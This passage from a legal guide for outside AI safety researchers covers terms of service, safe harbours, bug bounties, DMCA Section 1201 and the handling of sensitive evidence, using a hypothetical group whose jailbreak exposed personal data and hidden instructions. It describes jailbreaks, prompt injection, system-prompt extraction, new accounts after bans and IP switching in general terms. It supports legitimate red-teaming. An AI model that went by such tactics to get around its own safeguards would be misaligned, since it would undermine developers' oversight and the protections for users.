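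A developer that sues for breach of contract generally has to prove that the breach caused a financial loss. That is hard when the customer typed some prompts, paid the bill and disrupted nobody's service. The developer could claim the cost of investigating, but it would struggle to claim the cost of repair, because the flaw existed before Saltmarsh found it. Business lost through bad publicity is also a weak basis for a contract claim, and a federal judge rejected such a claim in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). Damages could be much larger if the researcher had used a model's answers to build a rival product, because the developer could then claim for lost sales.

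Under OpenAI's terms, most disputes go to private arbitration after the two sides have tried for 60 days to settle informally. A new user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. But OpenAI can still go straight to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. For a small research group, such an order is probably a bigger threat than damages, because OpenAI doesn't have to put a dollar figure on its loss to get one.

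The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. OpenAI's applies only to businesses and organisations, and only to claims by third parties. If one of the strangers in Saltmarsh's log sued the chatbot's developer over the leaked address, the developer could use a clause like OpenAI's to ask Saltmarsh to pay, by arguing that the claim arose from Saltmarsh's use of the service. Anthropic's indemnity also applies to individuals and covers losses from a user's breach of the terms, including reasonable lawyers' fees. A court probably would not make a good-faith researcher pay for a leak that the product caused, but a group with four staff and no lawyer should know that the clause exists.

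### The seven developers in 2024

Much of the current debate about these terms goes back to a March 2024 paper on safe harbours by Longpre and colleagues. They compared seven developers' policies and found that none gave full legal protection to research on flaws outside traditional security.

| Developer | Protection for outside researchers in early 2024 | Appeal against a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research and some model safety research | Yes |
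| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research, at the company's sole discretion | No |
| Meta | Safe harbour for security and some privacy research, at the company's sole discretion | No |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial testing if the tester reported violations at once, but no legal promise | No |
| Google | None | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the paper, but the scope was still unclear. OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask how its usage policy applied to research.

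Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They kept most of the details confidential to protect the researchers, but they could describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could closely imitate copyrighted films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You".

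In the informal discussions behind the paper, researchers described choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or sharing results only with personal contacts. The discussions did not include anyone already scared away by the terms. Researchers also reported that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so breaking a strict term did not necessarily lead to a ban. Some researchers chose Meta's Llama models because they could download and test them on their own computers without risking an account. That is still a good option when the research question doesn't depend on a particular commercial product, but the researcher has to read the model's licence.

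The paper proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly penalised.

The paper suggested making account protection workable by having researchers register their projects in advance, with their affiliation, topic and timetable. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan. A researcher could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide in about 30 days. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers, so that companies couldn't choose only those friendly to them.

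An open letter asked AI developers to voluntarily adopt safe harbour protections for researchers. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed the letter, and Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues warned in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that researchers risked suspension or a lawsuit. The Federation of American Scientists wanted Congress to write a safe harbour into law, because a year after companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outside reporting, few had done much about it.

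### Where the developers stand now

OpenAI has moved furthest, though its rules are spread over several pages. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some findings that aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts vulnerabilities that expose OpenAI's proprietary information and prompt injection attacks that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. If Saltmarsh's hidden instructions came from OpenAI, Saltmarsh could argue that they belong in this programme, but it would have to report the jailbreak elsewhere.

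A finding that earns no reward may still have legal protection. As of July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty rules excluded jailbreaks from rewards but extended the safe harbour to research on "model issues" that followed the policy. The rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement, so they would override the ban on bypassing safeguards. But they limited testing to systems that were in scope, which made the protection less certain. A researcher who wants to rely on it should check that the wording is still in the rules and ask OpenAI to confirm that it covers the planned work.

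Anthropic's position on legal protection has changed less. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) still excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models, and the safe harbour still applies only if the company decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, without saying whether the testing was allowed. Its approach to account bans has improved somewhat, since the consumer terms now refer to an appeals process that Longpre and colleagues did not find in 2024.

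Google's API terms still prohibited bypassing safety features in April 2025, with only the discretionary exception for scientific work. The 2024 comparison is a starting point for Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney, but anyone planning to test their models should read the current policies.

### HackerOne's two safe harbours, clause by clause

Companies can adopt a standard safe harbour instead of writing their own. HackerOne has offered one for security research since 2022, and on 20 January 2026 it added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reported that the company had earlier asked the Justice Department to explain how its charging policy applied to AI.

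| | Gold Standard Safe Harbor (2022) | Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Security testing of websites, APIs, infrastructure and other software | Testing of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness |
| How a company adopts it | Automatic for new programmes unless the company opts out | The company has to turn it on |

A company can adopt either version or both. HackerOne notes that adoption doesn't change which systems a programme covers. A researcher who sees the AI badge on a company's page still has to check that the chatbot is on the list of covered systems.

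The *authorisation* clause commits the company to treating good-faith AI research as permitted. It probably has the most legal force, because it bears directly on a CFAA claim. A well-drafted clause lists the laws it covers. GitHub, for example, treats research under its policy as authorised under the CFAA, California's computer-crime law and the federal law on digital locks.

The *waiver* deals with the terms of service. Without it, a company could permit a test in its disclosure policy and forbid the same test in its customer contract. HackerOne says its version provides "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms. In its safe harbour, IBM waives any terms that conflict with its standard for good-faith research. Such a waiver should lift the ban on bypassing safeguards for the length of the project, but it shouldn't be read as permission to train a commercial rival on the results.

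A promise of *no legal action* needs careful reading, because a company that won't sue may still call the police, as Microsoft reserved the right to do after the Windows disclosures. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and IBM promises not to "recommend or pursue" legal action. *Safe Harbor*, a free template from the disclose.io project, uses the wording "initiate or support". Any of these is better for a researcher than a promise only not to sue.

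The *third-party* clause applies when someone other than the company brings the claim. Companies that adopt HackerOne's wording promise to support a researcher if a third party pursues them over authorised research. IBM gives a more specific but more limited promise to make its authorisation known. That could be valuable evidence, but the promise doesn't cover legal fees.

All of these clauses depend on who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practice, and the company shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. It also recommends that protection apply to good-faith work done before the researcher submits a report. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* gave the same advice for the 2022 version. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets Anthropic decide whether the researcher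 acted in good faith.

Anthropic's clause is also narrower in that Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't expressly authorise the research, waive the consumer terms or offer help against third parties. Anthropic may change the policy at any time, and the old version continues to apply only to vulnerabilities already disclosed. A researcher could therefore lose protection partway through a project if the policy changed before they submitted their report.

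HackerOne has not named any major AI developer as an adopter of the AI version. Its launch announcement mentions Anthropic only as a customer. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through a HackerOne form but applies its own disclosure policy to them. OpenAI ran its bounty on a competing platform, Bugcrowd, in 2024. Neither company responded when Johnson asked for comment on the launch. Adoption may have spread among companies that use AI in their products. HackerOne displays a badge on the page of any programme that has adopted the AI version, so researchers can check quickly.

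### What a company's promise cannot cover

A company's permission doesn't bind prosecutors, but it helps in a criminal case under the CFAA because it is evidence that the access was authorised. Other crimes don't depend on the company's consent. Longpre and colleagues give the example of knowingly prompting an image or video generator to make certain content, which can be illegal even if the purpose is red teaming. They think protection from criminal liability might require legislation.

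A company also can't waive other people's rights. If a test exposes a stranger's medical records, that person can still complain or sue, whatever the company promised the researcher.

A company cannot authorise tests on systems that belong to someone else. HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Anthropic's policy excludes systems run by its suppliers, even those at an Anthropic web address. OpenAI requires anyone testing the connections between its agents and third-party tools to follow the third parties' terms.

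Many companies build AI products on another developer's model. Suppose a shop runs its customer-service bot on a rented model and gives Saltmarsh permission to attack the bot. The shop can authorise tests of its own website and order database, but it probably cannot waive the model developer's ban on bypassing safeguards. The developer might also suspend the shop's account when the attacks begin. Saltmarsh would therefore need permission from both companies.

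### Confidentiality in bounties and access programmes

Permission often comes with a duty to keep quiet, either as a condition of a safe harbour or as part of a signed contract. A researcher who ignores a condition in a public disclosure policy mainly loses the safe harbour's protection and any reward, while one who breaks a signed non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can face a contract claim and a court order against publication.

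OpenAI's bounty rules in 2024 required researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until its security team authorised release. The team aimed to do so within 90 days of the report, but the rules gave researchers no right to publish if it took longer. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability, or even its existence, until it has given written notice, and it sets no time limit. It describes this as coordination over timing and promises never to restrict disclosure of similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. That promise would help Saltmarsh, whose jailbreak works on four companies' models. Anthropic encourages researchers in that position to report separately to each company.

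Programmes that invite jailbreaks tend to have stricter conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works on all its biosafety test questions, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign an NDA. OpenAI also runs a red-teaming network of outside experts. It selects the members and commissions the work, which Johnson says takes some members only five to ten hours a year.

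These programmes give legitimate testers a legal way to do work that the ordinary terms forbid. Secrecy clearly makes sense for a method of getting biological weapons advice out of a chatbot, but testers lose some independence under these agreements. A company that chooses the testers, sets the questions and controls publication can keep an unflattering result private for as long as the agreement allows.

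Saltmarsh should be especially careful about signing an NDA now that it has findings. A broadly worded agreement might cover everything Saltmarsh knows about the company's models, including the jailbreak it has already found. Before signing, Saltmarsh should give the company a dated list of earlier findings and have the agreement exclude them. It should also ask for an end date, and for exceptions that let it warn other affected developers and answer a regulator or a court.

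### Why developers restrict testing, and the reply

Developers have these rules partly because a researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same prompts. If claiming to do research were enough to unlock an account, fraudsters would make the same claim, and the company couldn't remove them until after they had done damage. Developers also want to protect trade secrets and customers' data.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who obey the law and follow the disclosure policy, whatever they call themselves, and that a court can check this afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to write phishing emails would not qualify and would face the same legal risk as before. They add that the present rules deter the wrong people, since honest researchers worry about terms of service more than criminals do.

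The reply works well for lawsuits, because a company loses nothing by waiting to see what the person did before deciding whether to sue. It is weaker for account bans. If a model is giving someone dangerous biological instructions, the company needs to act at once, and a review six weeks later would be too late. Longpre and colleagues recognise that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour, and they call for more empirical work on the trade-off. Advance registration seems reasonable for the most dangerous subjects, and OpenAI's biology programme already works roughly that way. It is much harder to justify requiring an interview and an NDA from someone who wants to test whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad diet advice.

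OpenAI has given a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty, saying they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That explains why it doesn't want to pay for each jailbreak, but it doesn't justify withholding legal protection from the people who find them. OpenAI's 2024 rules treated payment and legal protection separately.

### How to ask for permission

The best time to ask is before testing. OpenAI explains in its disclosure policy how to request authorisation, and Anthropic has an address for questions about whether planned research fits its policy. A useful request is short and specific. It should state:

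- who will do the testing, from which accounts and between which dates;
- which products and models they will test, and by what general methods;
- roughly how many prompts they will send, and whether they will use scripts;
- what they will do if the model returns personal data;
- when they hope to publish.

The request should then ask the company to confirm that the work is authorised, that conflicting terms don't apply to it, and that the company will not close the researchers' accounts over it without contacting them first. The reply should come from someone with authority to speak for the company, such as its legal or security team. A friendly message from an engineer on social media is much weaker evidence of permission. An unanswered request, like the email Longpre and colleagues sent, does not count as permission. A researcher who hears nothing can narrow the project to what the published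 policy clearly allows, test a downloadable model instead, or go ahead knowing that the account is at risk.

Saltmarsh has missed the best time to do this, which was before testing began. It can still look up the policies that were in force during its month of testing, save dated copies, and write to each developer asking for confirmation that it will treat the completed work as good-faith research. Saltmarsh would be admitting to the testing in these letters, so a lawyer should review them before they are sent. The staff should stop testing the four companies' models until the developers reply.

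## Check whether the testing bypassed a digital lock

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because digital technology had made perfect, large-scale copying easy. Copyright also covers software, so researchers have worried that a jailbreak might count as bypassing a digital lock.

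The testing probably didn't bypass a digital lock. In October 2024 the head of the Copyright Office concluded that researchers are unlikely to violate Section 1201 by using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban or getting around rate limits, which cap how many prompts a user can send. But courts don't have to agree, and some kinds of testing are still risky, such as breaking encryption to study a model for bias.

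### What Section 1201 forbids

A researcher breaks the main ban only if all of these are true:

- There is a copyrighted work behind the lock. A computer program can qualify, but plain facts, such as the two addresses in Saltmarsh's log, do not.
- The lock "effectively controls access" to the work. This means that people normally have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Typing a password is the standard example.
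- The researcher circumvents the lock, for instance by decrypting, bypassing or disabling it.
- The copyright owner has not authorised this.

Because of the last condition, a developer's written permission also protects a researcher from a Section 1201 claim over that developer's own software.

Separate rules ban making, selling or giving away a product designed primarily to bypass digital locks, or marketing a product for that purpose. A researcher who can lawfully bypass a lock may therefore still be barred from sharing the program that does it.

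Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and a court order to stop it. A claimant who can't prove a loss can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted each of a thousand prompts as a separate act, the minimum would be $200,000. The court can reduce the award if the defendant had no reason to know that the conduct was illegal. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so Saltmarsh's unpaid testing is unlikely to qualify. The maximum penalty for a first offence is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison.

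### Permanent and temporary exemptions

Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into the law, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The security testing exemption requires authorisation from the computer's owner or operator, so it doesn't help someone who tests a commercial chatbot without permission.

The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. There were two in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban on circumvention is probably hindering lawful uses of a type of work, or will do so within three years. Hypothetical harm isn't enough, nor is harm from another cause.

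A temporary exemption covers only the act of circumvention. The Librarian cannot lift the bans on tools or excuse anyone from a contract or from other laws such as the CFAA.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the outcome.

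Supporters soon asked for a broader exemption that would cover research into AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The supporters included HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy, a group of academics, and the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of security research. They said the existing exemption for security research might not cover this work, and that researchers were avoiding it for fear of account bans and lawsuits. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research.

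The opponents were the app developers' association ACT, a coalition of copyright owners, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No major AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The disc-licensing bodies worried that, because manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, an exemption for AI might let people break the locks on films. Opponents also said that it was too early to make new law about AI, that supporters had not identified any real lock, and that the companies' terms of service were the obstacle to the research.

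The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted that last argument. She considered only generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because supporters had given no example of Section 1201 hindering research on models that people can download. She thought the research was valuable and probably a fair use of any copyrighted material involved. But she recommended refusing the petition because a company can shut researchers out of its own servers whatever copyright law permits, and because the methods researchers described didn't appear to be circumvention.

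There was also little evidence of harm. During a jailbreak study called Masterkey, the Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts on its chatbot, so the researchers ran only a small experiment there. They didn't say that Section 1201 had deterred them, and they tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Despite Midjourney's bans, Reid Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the Register saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim. Supporters cited the safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues, but it gave no specific example of research dropped because of Section 1201.

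The Register also warned that an exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*.

### Accounts, rate limits and jailbreaks

The reasons for the refusal are more useful to researchers than a narrow exemption might have been. The Register considered each barrier that supporters had described.

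A login is a digital lock, and hacking past it could violate Section 1201. But most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password isn't circumvention, even if the person wasn't authorized to use it. The Register applied this reasoning to people who open a new account after a ban. She said she wasn't endorsing the practice, and it is one of the riskier things a researcher can do under the CFAA.

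Rate limits don't fit the definition of a lock because users only have to slow down to satisfy them, not enter anything. Software can deal with a limit by waiting longer after each error message, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. The U.S. Copyright Office treated this as closer to following the rules than breaking them. Some researchers instead switch between internet addresses. The Register of Copyrights thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, but she had little evidence about it and relied mainly on a single trial court decision from 2016.

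The safety guardrails the Register considered were filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions, and training that makes the model refuse. None requires a user to supply particular information to gain access, since an almost endless variety of prompts will produce an answer. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a guardrail's purpose, but as far as the Register could tell, the system processes it like any other prompt and the guardrail keeps running. The attack closest to traditional circumvention adds a string of apparently random text to a request, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

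She also considered fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even by accident, which makes it hard to call that training an effective lock.

Under this reasoning, Saltmarsh's jailbreak is probably safe from a Section 1201 claim. It is also unclear what copyrighted work the staff would have accessed. The Register noted that nobody has settled whether copyright protects AI models, and that people who use a chatbot over the internet may never have access to the model itself.

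### The disagreement over hidden instructions

The Register has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. NTIA (2024) supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to obtain a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. The Register replied only that jailbreak prompting, as the exemption's supporters had described it, was unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

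Of Saltmarsh's three findings, the hidden instructions therefore carry the most risk under Section 1201. Copyright may protect the text if it is long and original enough, and the developer took steps to keep users from seeing it. The Register's view still seems better. A model that has learned to refuse most requests for a text doesn't lock it away as a password does, and no authorised customer gets access by supplying a key. But a developer's lawyer could quote NTIA, so the staff should keep a record showing that they obtained the instructions by typing ordinary prompts and did not decrypt or disable anything.

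### What weight a court would give the 2024 finding

A court can treat the Register's reading as persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means and give an agency's opinion as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The Register's reasoning is detailed and draws on earlier cases, which should help a researcher. But she limited it to the evidence in front of her and used words such as "unlikely" and "does not appear". She also didn't hear from any developer who wanted to prove that its filter was a lock. The suggestion that guardrails might be locks came mainly from the researchers, who needed an exemption only if their own methods were potentially illegal.

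Some advocates have described the result more firmly than the Register did. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* lists jailbreak prompts and prompt injection among methods that "do not violate Section 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also includes prompt injection. But the Register's analysis of guardrails covers fine-tuning and prompts that researchers type themselves, and doesn't discuss text planted for someone else's AI assistant to read.

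A developer suing in California would probably rely on *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and evaded Warden, Blizzard's software for detecting such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to parts of the live game, and that MDY had broken the ban on circumvention tools even though its customers weren't infringing copyright. A developer could argue that a safety filter resembles Warden, since both monitor what people do on a live service. The comparison is weak for most jailbreaks, because Warden kept people out of a game that Blizzard had created, while a safety filter stops a model from writing something new. It is stronger for jailbreaks that extract a model's hidden instructions, because those instructions already exist.

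If a company threatens Saltmarsh with Section 1201 over the jailbreak, the staff's lawyer can reply with the relevant pages of the Register's recommendation. That may end the matter, but it won't stop a determined company from suing.

### What remains risky, and what the security exemption covers

The clearest remaining legal risk is breaking real encryption or copy protection for research that isn't about security. Suppose a researcher buys a phone with an AI app on it and decrypts the app's program files. The temporary exemption for good-faith security research may apply if the aim is to find out whether an attacker could steal users' messages, but probably not if the aim is to find out whether the app treats users differently by race.

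The security exemption applies to computer programs. The Justice Department took the definition of good-faith research in its CFAA charging policy from this exemption, so both focus on a "security flaw or vulnerability". The exemption also requires that the program run on a device the researcher acquired lawfully, unless the computer's owner or operator has authorised the work. The researcher also must not use or keep the results in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

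The exemption is useful for testing AI in phones, cars and household devices, but it does little for someone testing a commercial chatbot without permission, because the program runs on the developer's servers. NTIA asked the Register to read the phrase about security flaws as covering at least some biased or discriminatory output. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption and the condition about lawful acquisition or authorisation would still exclude most of this research.

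If a jailbreak prompt isn't circumvention, a script that sends jailbreak prompts shouldn't be an illegal circumvention tool either. Sharing a program that decrypts protected model files is much riskier, even though its code may have some free-speech protection, and the security exemption doesn't cover it.

### The 2027 cycle

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposed rules on 28 October. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption she received a petition for, except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition. *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, also from the Office, includes a petition for good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue in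 its present form.

There is no existing exemption for AI trustworthiness research to renew, so one would have to come from a new petition. The Office has grouped the new requests and the disputed medical one into ten classes. Its overview page names only Class 8, on repair. The October notice has the full list, which would show whether any class covers AI research.

If AI research is on that list, supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their legal arguments and evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Supporters can't save evidence for the reply round, because the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) rules out new issues and evidence at that stage.

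Researchers who abandon a project because of Section 1201 can prepare for later rulemaking cycles by writing down what they planned to test, which lock was in the way and what legal advice they received. In 2024, the Register said that supporters of an exemption didn't necessarily need to produce a threatening letter, but they had no concrete example to show her.

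## Check what the evidence contains before sending it

Most jailbreak transcripts are legal to keep and to send. The exceptions are those containing sexual images of children, other people's personal data, a developer's confidential material or instructions for making weapons. A good motive gives almost no protection to someone holding sexual images of children. Researchers have more legal latitude with the other three kinds of material if they show as little of it as possible to as few people as possible.

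| Content | Never do this | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, real or synthetic | Generate, copy or forward them | A written note of the product, account and time | A report to the police, and a description in words to the developer |
| Leaked personal data | Prompt for more after the first disclosure | One encrypted copy, for a limited time | A redacted sample |
| Hidden instructions, parameters or code | Log in under a false identity, or try out passwords found in the material | One encrypted copy of what the model returned | The full text to its owner only |
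| Weapons instructions | Push for a complete recipe, or test whether it works | The prompt, and the answer with technical details removed | A short description to the developer's safety team |

Saltmarsh's evidence contains personal data and hidden instructions. It may also contain weapons instructions, depending on what the staff asked for when they tested the jailbreak.

### Sexual images of children

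The term for this material in US statutes is "child pornography", but courts increasingly call it child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The main federal offences are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| Offence | Images covered | State of mind that prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2251 | Images made by using a real child | The person used the child in order to make an image; most courts don't require proof that the person knew the child's age |
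| Section 2252 | Images made by using a real child | The person knowingly sent, received, distributed or possessed them |
| Section 2252A | The same images, realistic computer-generated ones, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child | The person knowingly sent, received, distributed or possessed them, or knowingly accessed them with intent to view |
| Section 2252A(a)(7) | Pictures altered to show an identifiable child | The person knowingly produced them with intent to distribute, or knowingly distributed them |
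| Section 1466A | Obscene images, including drawings and fully synthetic pictures | The person knowingly produced, distributed, received or possessed them |

A person must know the relevant facts to be guilty of possessing or distributing this material, so Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI paper is inaccurate when it calls these strict-liability offences, a term that usually means such knowledge isn't required. A researcher who receives ten thousand AI-generated images, with no reason to suspect that one is illegal, does not knowingly possess that one. The paper's warning still holds, because a researcher who recognises the image and keeps it as evidence does have the required knowledge. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so deliberately not looking is no solution.

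Under section 2252A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a first offence of receiving or distributing CSAM carries five to 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the image shows a prepubescent child or one under 12. Attempts carry the same penalties, so a tester who asks an image generator for CSAM could face a charge even if the model refuses.

Section 2252A has no exemption for research or red teaming. The nearest thing is a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows a similar defence in section 2252. It is a poor fit for AI testing:

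- It applies to possession, and a prosecutor could charge someone who prompted a generator with receiving the image instead.
- Some image generators return four pictures for each prompt, so a single test could exceed the limit.
- The person must not let anyone except law enforcement see the image. A researcher who shows it to a colleague, or even to a lawyer, may lose the defence.

Section 2252A also has a defence for images made without any real child, but it doesn't cover altered pictures of an identifiable child. The defendant has to prove that no real child was used, which may be hard without knowing what pictures the developer used to train the model. Prosecutors can also charge under section 1466A, which doesn't require a real child.

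They did so against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the images in the charges didn't depict a real child. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Judge Lee (2026) explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and that the court had to follow it despite concerns about modern image generators. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

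The ruling gives researchers little protection. The charges for producing and distributing the images remain, and a tester would commit both acts by generating an image and attaching it to a report. The protection for possession also depends on the privacy of the home, so Saltmarsh could not safely rely on it in an office.

A researcher who finds such an image should stop testing and call a lawyer, without sending the lawyer the image. The researcher should report it to the police or the FBI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also takes reports through its CyberTipline, where Meta reported the messages that led to the Anderegg case. But the possession defence refers to a law enforcement agency, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a CyberTipline report alone is enough. The researcher can describe the finding in words and let officers decide how to collect the image.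 The researcher needs to tell the developer only the product, the time, the account and that the model produced illegal material.

Ordinary reporting forms rarely explain any of this. The comparison table in the FLARE-AI paper marks only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database, as giving guidance on CSAM. The paper's text adds that Google's vulnerability programme directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI's form asks about CSAM at the start. It directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities and doesn't let them continue with the ordinary report.

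Testers can learn something about an image generator's safeguards without taking this risk. For example, if the developer's rules forbid lawful nudity of fictional adults and the testers have permission, they could check whether the filter blocks it. A failure is worth reporting, though it doesn't prove that the model would also produce illegal images.

### The UK's scheme for authorised testing

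The UK has decided to let some testers run tests that would otherwise be illegal. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law prevented companies from testing, or made it very risky to test, whether their models could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who hadn't consented. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

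Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect on 29 June 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, but doesn't itself give anyone a defence. The defence would protect only testers the minister had authorised. The regulations can provide for conditions and fees, and for the minister to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

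A tester in the UK therefore needs to confirm that the regulations are in force and obtain an authorisation before starting. A developer's permission does not replace that authorisation, and the scheme does not protect against prosecution in the United States.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It covers programs, electronic information and online services, so it could apply to a researcher who downloads a model that someone has modified to create CSAM. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers could use the testing scheme to let relevant organisations possess such tools.

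Another provision that had not taken effect by August would extend the ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to advice on creating these images. A saved jailbreak prompt might count as such advice, although the existing offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess the material. Until the law is clearer, a UK researcher should take legal advice before keeping a working prompt of this kind.

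### Personal data that a model leaked

The two names and addresses in Saltmarsh's log are much easier to handle. The United States has no general federal privacy law that bars a small non-profit from holding them. State consumer-privacy laws mostly apply to larger businesses, and many exempt non-profits. The federal medical privacy rules bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so they usually don't apply to an outsider who receives a leaked patient record by accident.

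If someone stole Saltmarsh's copy, Saltmarsh could have its own duty to notify the people affected. Every state has a law requiring organisations to notify people about certain data breaches. These laws typically cover a name combined with something like a Social Security number or bank details, so names and home addresses alone would not normally trigger them. The theft of a tester's copy would be more likely to trigger them if the chatbot had leaked customers' bank details.

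Researchers in Europe have broader duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, storing or forwarding the log counts as processing personal data. The researcher needs a legal basis and must keep no more than the purpose requires. If the researcher's copy leaks, they may have only 72 hours to notify a regulator. University researchers, including those in the United States, may also need to tell their ethics board that the project now involves identifiable people.

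The safest first report contains no real personal data. Saltmarsh can replace the two entries with "Person A, full name and home address" and "Person B, full name and home address", then give the time of the test and the conversation ID. The developer can probably find the original in its own records. If it can't, Saltmarsh can offer the unredacted passage through an encrypted channel to a named member of the security team.

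Some common ways of hiding data don't work. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it. Replacing an address with a hash, a code computed from the original text, is also weak, because someone with a list of addresses can compute their codes and look for a match. Pasting the log into another company's chatbot to tidy up the report would disclose the data to that company.

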